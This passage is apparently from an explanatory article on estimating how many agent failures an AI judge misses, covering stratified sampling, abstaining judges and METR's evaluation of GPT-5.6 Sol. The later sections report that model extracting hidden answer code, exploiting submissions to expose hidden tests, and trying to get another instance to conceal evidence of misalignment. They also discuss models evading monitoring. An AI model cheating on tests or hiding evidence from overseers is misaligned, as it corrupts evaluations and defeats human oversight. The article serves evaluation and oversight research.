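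Varying the review probabilities saves little in Kim's examples. The largest saving is 12.9%, when R² is 0.8 for some cases and 0.1 for others. But these examples assume that human verdicts vary equally in every group. In the running example, a quarter of the flagged transcripts are failures, compared with only 0.4% of the unrecalled ones, so verdicts vary much more among the flagged transcripts, and the choice of which transcripts to read matters more.

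### How to spend 850 more readings

Suppose the evaluator can afford 1,500 readings. People have read the 650 flagged transcripts and found 160 failures, leaving 850 readings.

The evaluator could lower the recall threshold to 1.106. With the normally distributed scores assumed earlier, 1,500 transcripts score at least that high, including 1,317 sound transcripts (13.4% of all sound transcripts) and 183 failures (91.7% of all failures). Reading the additional 850 transcripts therefore finds about 23 more failures, but does not provide an estimate of how many remain.

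Alternatively, people could read 850 of the 9,350 unrecalled transcripts at random. Each stands for 9,350/850 = 11 transcripts. The sample would contain 850 × 40/9,350 = 3.6 failures on average. The variance of that number, allowing for the share of the group that people read, is

850 × 0.00428 × 0.99572 × (8,500/9,349) = 3.29

The square root of the variance is 1.81, and multiplying that by 11 gives a standard error of 20 missed failures. If the sample contains four failures, the estimate is 44 missed failures, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 112. The judge's sensitivity is then between 59% and 93%.

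Sampling more heavily just below the threshold makes the estimate more precise. Dividing the unrecalled transcripts at a score of 1.0, and using the rule for optimal samples, gives:

| First-pass score | Transcripts | Missed failures | Readings | Weight | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.645 | 1,091 | 26 | 279 | 3.9 | 74 |
| Below 1.0 | 8,259 | 14 | 571 | 14.5 | 188 |

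The variances add up to 262, so the standard error is 16. If reviewers find seven failures in the upper group and one in the lower, they estimate 7 × 3.9 + 14.5, or about 42 missed failures. Adding another split at 0.5 would reduce the standard error only to 15.

This design assumes that the judge's scores are informative below the threshold. If missed failures were spread evenly over all scores, the standard error would be 22, only slightly worse than for a simple random sample. Lowering the threshold would lose far more of its value, because the 850 readings would find about four more failures instead of 23.

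The evaluator can also combine the two uses. Lowering the threshold to 1.3 takes 475 readings and finds about 16 more failures. The evaluator can then use the other 375 readings on a random sample of the remaining 8,875 transcripts, which contain about 23 failures.

| Use of the 850 readings | Further failures found, on average | Standard error of the missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 1.106 | 23 | no estimate |
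| Lower it to 1.3 and sample 375 of the rest | 17 | 23 |
| Random sample of all unrecalled transcripts | 4 | 20 |
| Sample divided at a score of 1.0 | 8 | 16 |

The combined plan finds about three-quarters as many failures as the lower threshold and still gives an estimate, so it suits an evaluator who has to repair the damage. But its sample of 375 transcripts is small. More than a third of the time, the sample would contain no failures, and the evaluator could then say only that at most about 70 were left.

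The divided sample is best for reporting the failure rate. The evaluator has counted 160 failures and estimates about 40 more, so the estimated rate is 2%, with a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. Reading 1,500 transcripts at random would give a standard error of 0.33 points, which PPI++ would reduce to 0.30. Using the judge to choose which transcripts people read therefore improves the estimate much more than using it to correct a random sample. All these figures assume that reviewers do not report sound transcripts as failures.

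### Judges that abstain

In the designs above, people read transcripts that look suspicious. A judge can instead hand off cases when its confidence is low. *Trust or Escalate*, a paper submitted to ICLR 2025, describes such a system for choosing the better of two answers. A cheap judge gives a verdict if its confidence reaches a set level, and otherwise hands the case to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict and a person can decide.

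Judges tend to be overconfident when asked how sure they are. The system therefore shows the judge example preferences from several human annotators, one annotator at a time, and treats disagreement between the resulting verdicts as a sign of uncertainty. With GPT-4 as the judge, this more than halved the average gap between the judge's confidence and its agreement with people.

The researchers set the confidence level using cases with human labels. They start with a very strict level and lower it in steps. At each step they calculate an upper confidence limit on how often people disagree with the verdicts the judge gives at that level, and they stop before this limit exceeds the allowed rate. This guarantees, with a chosen probability, that people will agree with at least a given share of the judge's verdicts.

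On a set of text summaries, higher targets left more cases undecided:

| Target agreement with people | Cases the system decides |
|---|---|
| 70% | 96% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 95% | 29% |

At the 90% target, the system met its guarantee in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. If it decided the same share of 10,000 transcripts, people would have to read the remaining 4,400 or so.

The guarantee covers only the cases that the system decides, and it holds on average across them. That is reasonable for choosing between two answers, but it offers little protection against missing rare failures. A judge that passed every transcript could meet even the 95% target, because sound transcripts are so common. Restricting the guarantee to passed transcripts would limit the elusion rate, but that rate can be low even when the judge misses many failures.

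A judge can also be confidently wrong about a whole kind of failure, so an evaluator who uses abstention still needs a random sample of the confident passes.

### Counting cheating in METR's time horizons

How an evaluator counts detected failures can matter more than any of these corrections. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests.

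| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

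A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator scores detected cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It solves 30 properly, cheats successfully on 40 and fails 30, and the evaluator detects 32 of the 40 cheats. The success rate is 38% if detected cheating counts as failure, 56% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 70% if it counts as success. The model passes the 50% mark at this task length under two of the three rules.

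Missed cheating also raises the measured success rate in the example. The model properly solved 30% of the tasks, but even the strictest rule gives 38%, because the eight undetected cheats count as successes. Any cheating that METR did not detect would also count as success, so its figure of 11.3 hours could overstate what the model can do within the rules. The figure could also be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

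An evaluator should therefore publish the result under each treatment, as METR did. Closely reading a random sample of the apparent successes would help to show how much cheating the detection missed.

### What reports from deployment can reveal

Once an agent is in use, users and monitoring systems may report failures that the evaluation missed. These reports are particularly useful for failures too rare to appear in testing. A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs would probably not occur in 10,000 test transcripts, but it would occur about 100 times in ten million runs. If people reported only one in 100 of those failures, the developer would still receive one report on average, and could then search for similar cases.

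User reports are much less reliable for estimating a failure rate, because the evaluator has to know what share of failures users report. The failures that the judge flagged can give a rough estimate of that share, if nobody fixed them before users could notice. Suppose users report 40 of the 160 flagged failures, or a quarter, and ten failures in transcripts that the judge passed. If users are equally likely to report both kinds, the judge missed about 40 failures. But if users tend to overlook the same failures as the judge, and report only 5% of those it missed, the judge missed about 200.

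This problem is worse when the agent conceals its failures. METR writes that OpenAI shared incidents from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including some in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with its developer's intentions). METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's extensive monitoring had caught this behaviour, since this suggests that monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. That is plausible, but the incidents show only that the monitoring catches some concealment. The share it catches cannot be estimated from them, just as the share of failures the judge catches cannot be estimated from its 160 confirmed failures.

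For the same reason, a fall in the number of reports may or may not mean that the behaviour has become rarer. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. If developers train a model until the reports stop, they may have removed the behaviour or only its visible signs. OpenAI chose not to train against the model's written reasoning, in order to reduce the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there, and METR praises this decision.

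METR argues that a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are evading monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR conducted its own evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight. Someone with deep access could look for unnoticed failures by reading a random sample of deployment transcripts that no user or monitor had reported. They would still miss any failures the agent had hidden well enough to mislead them too.
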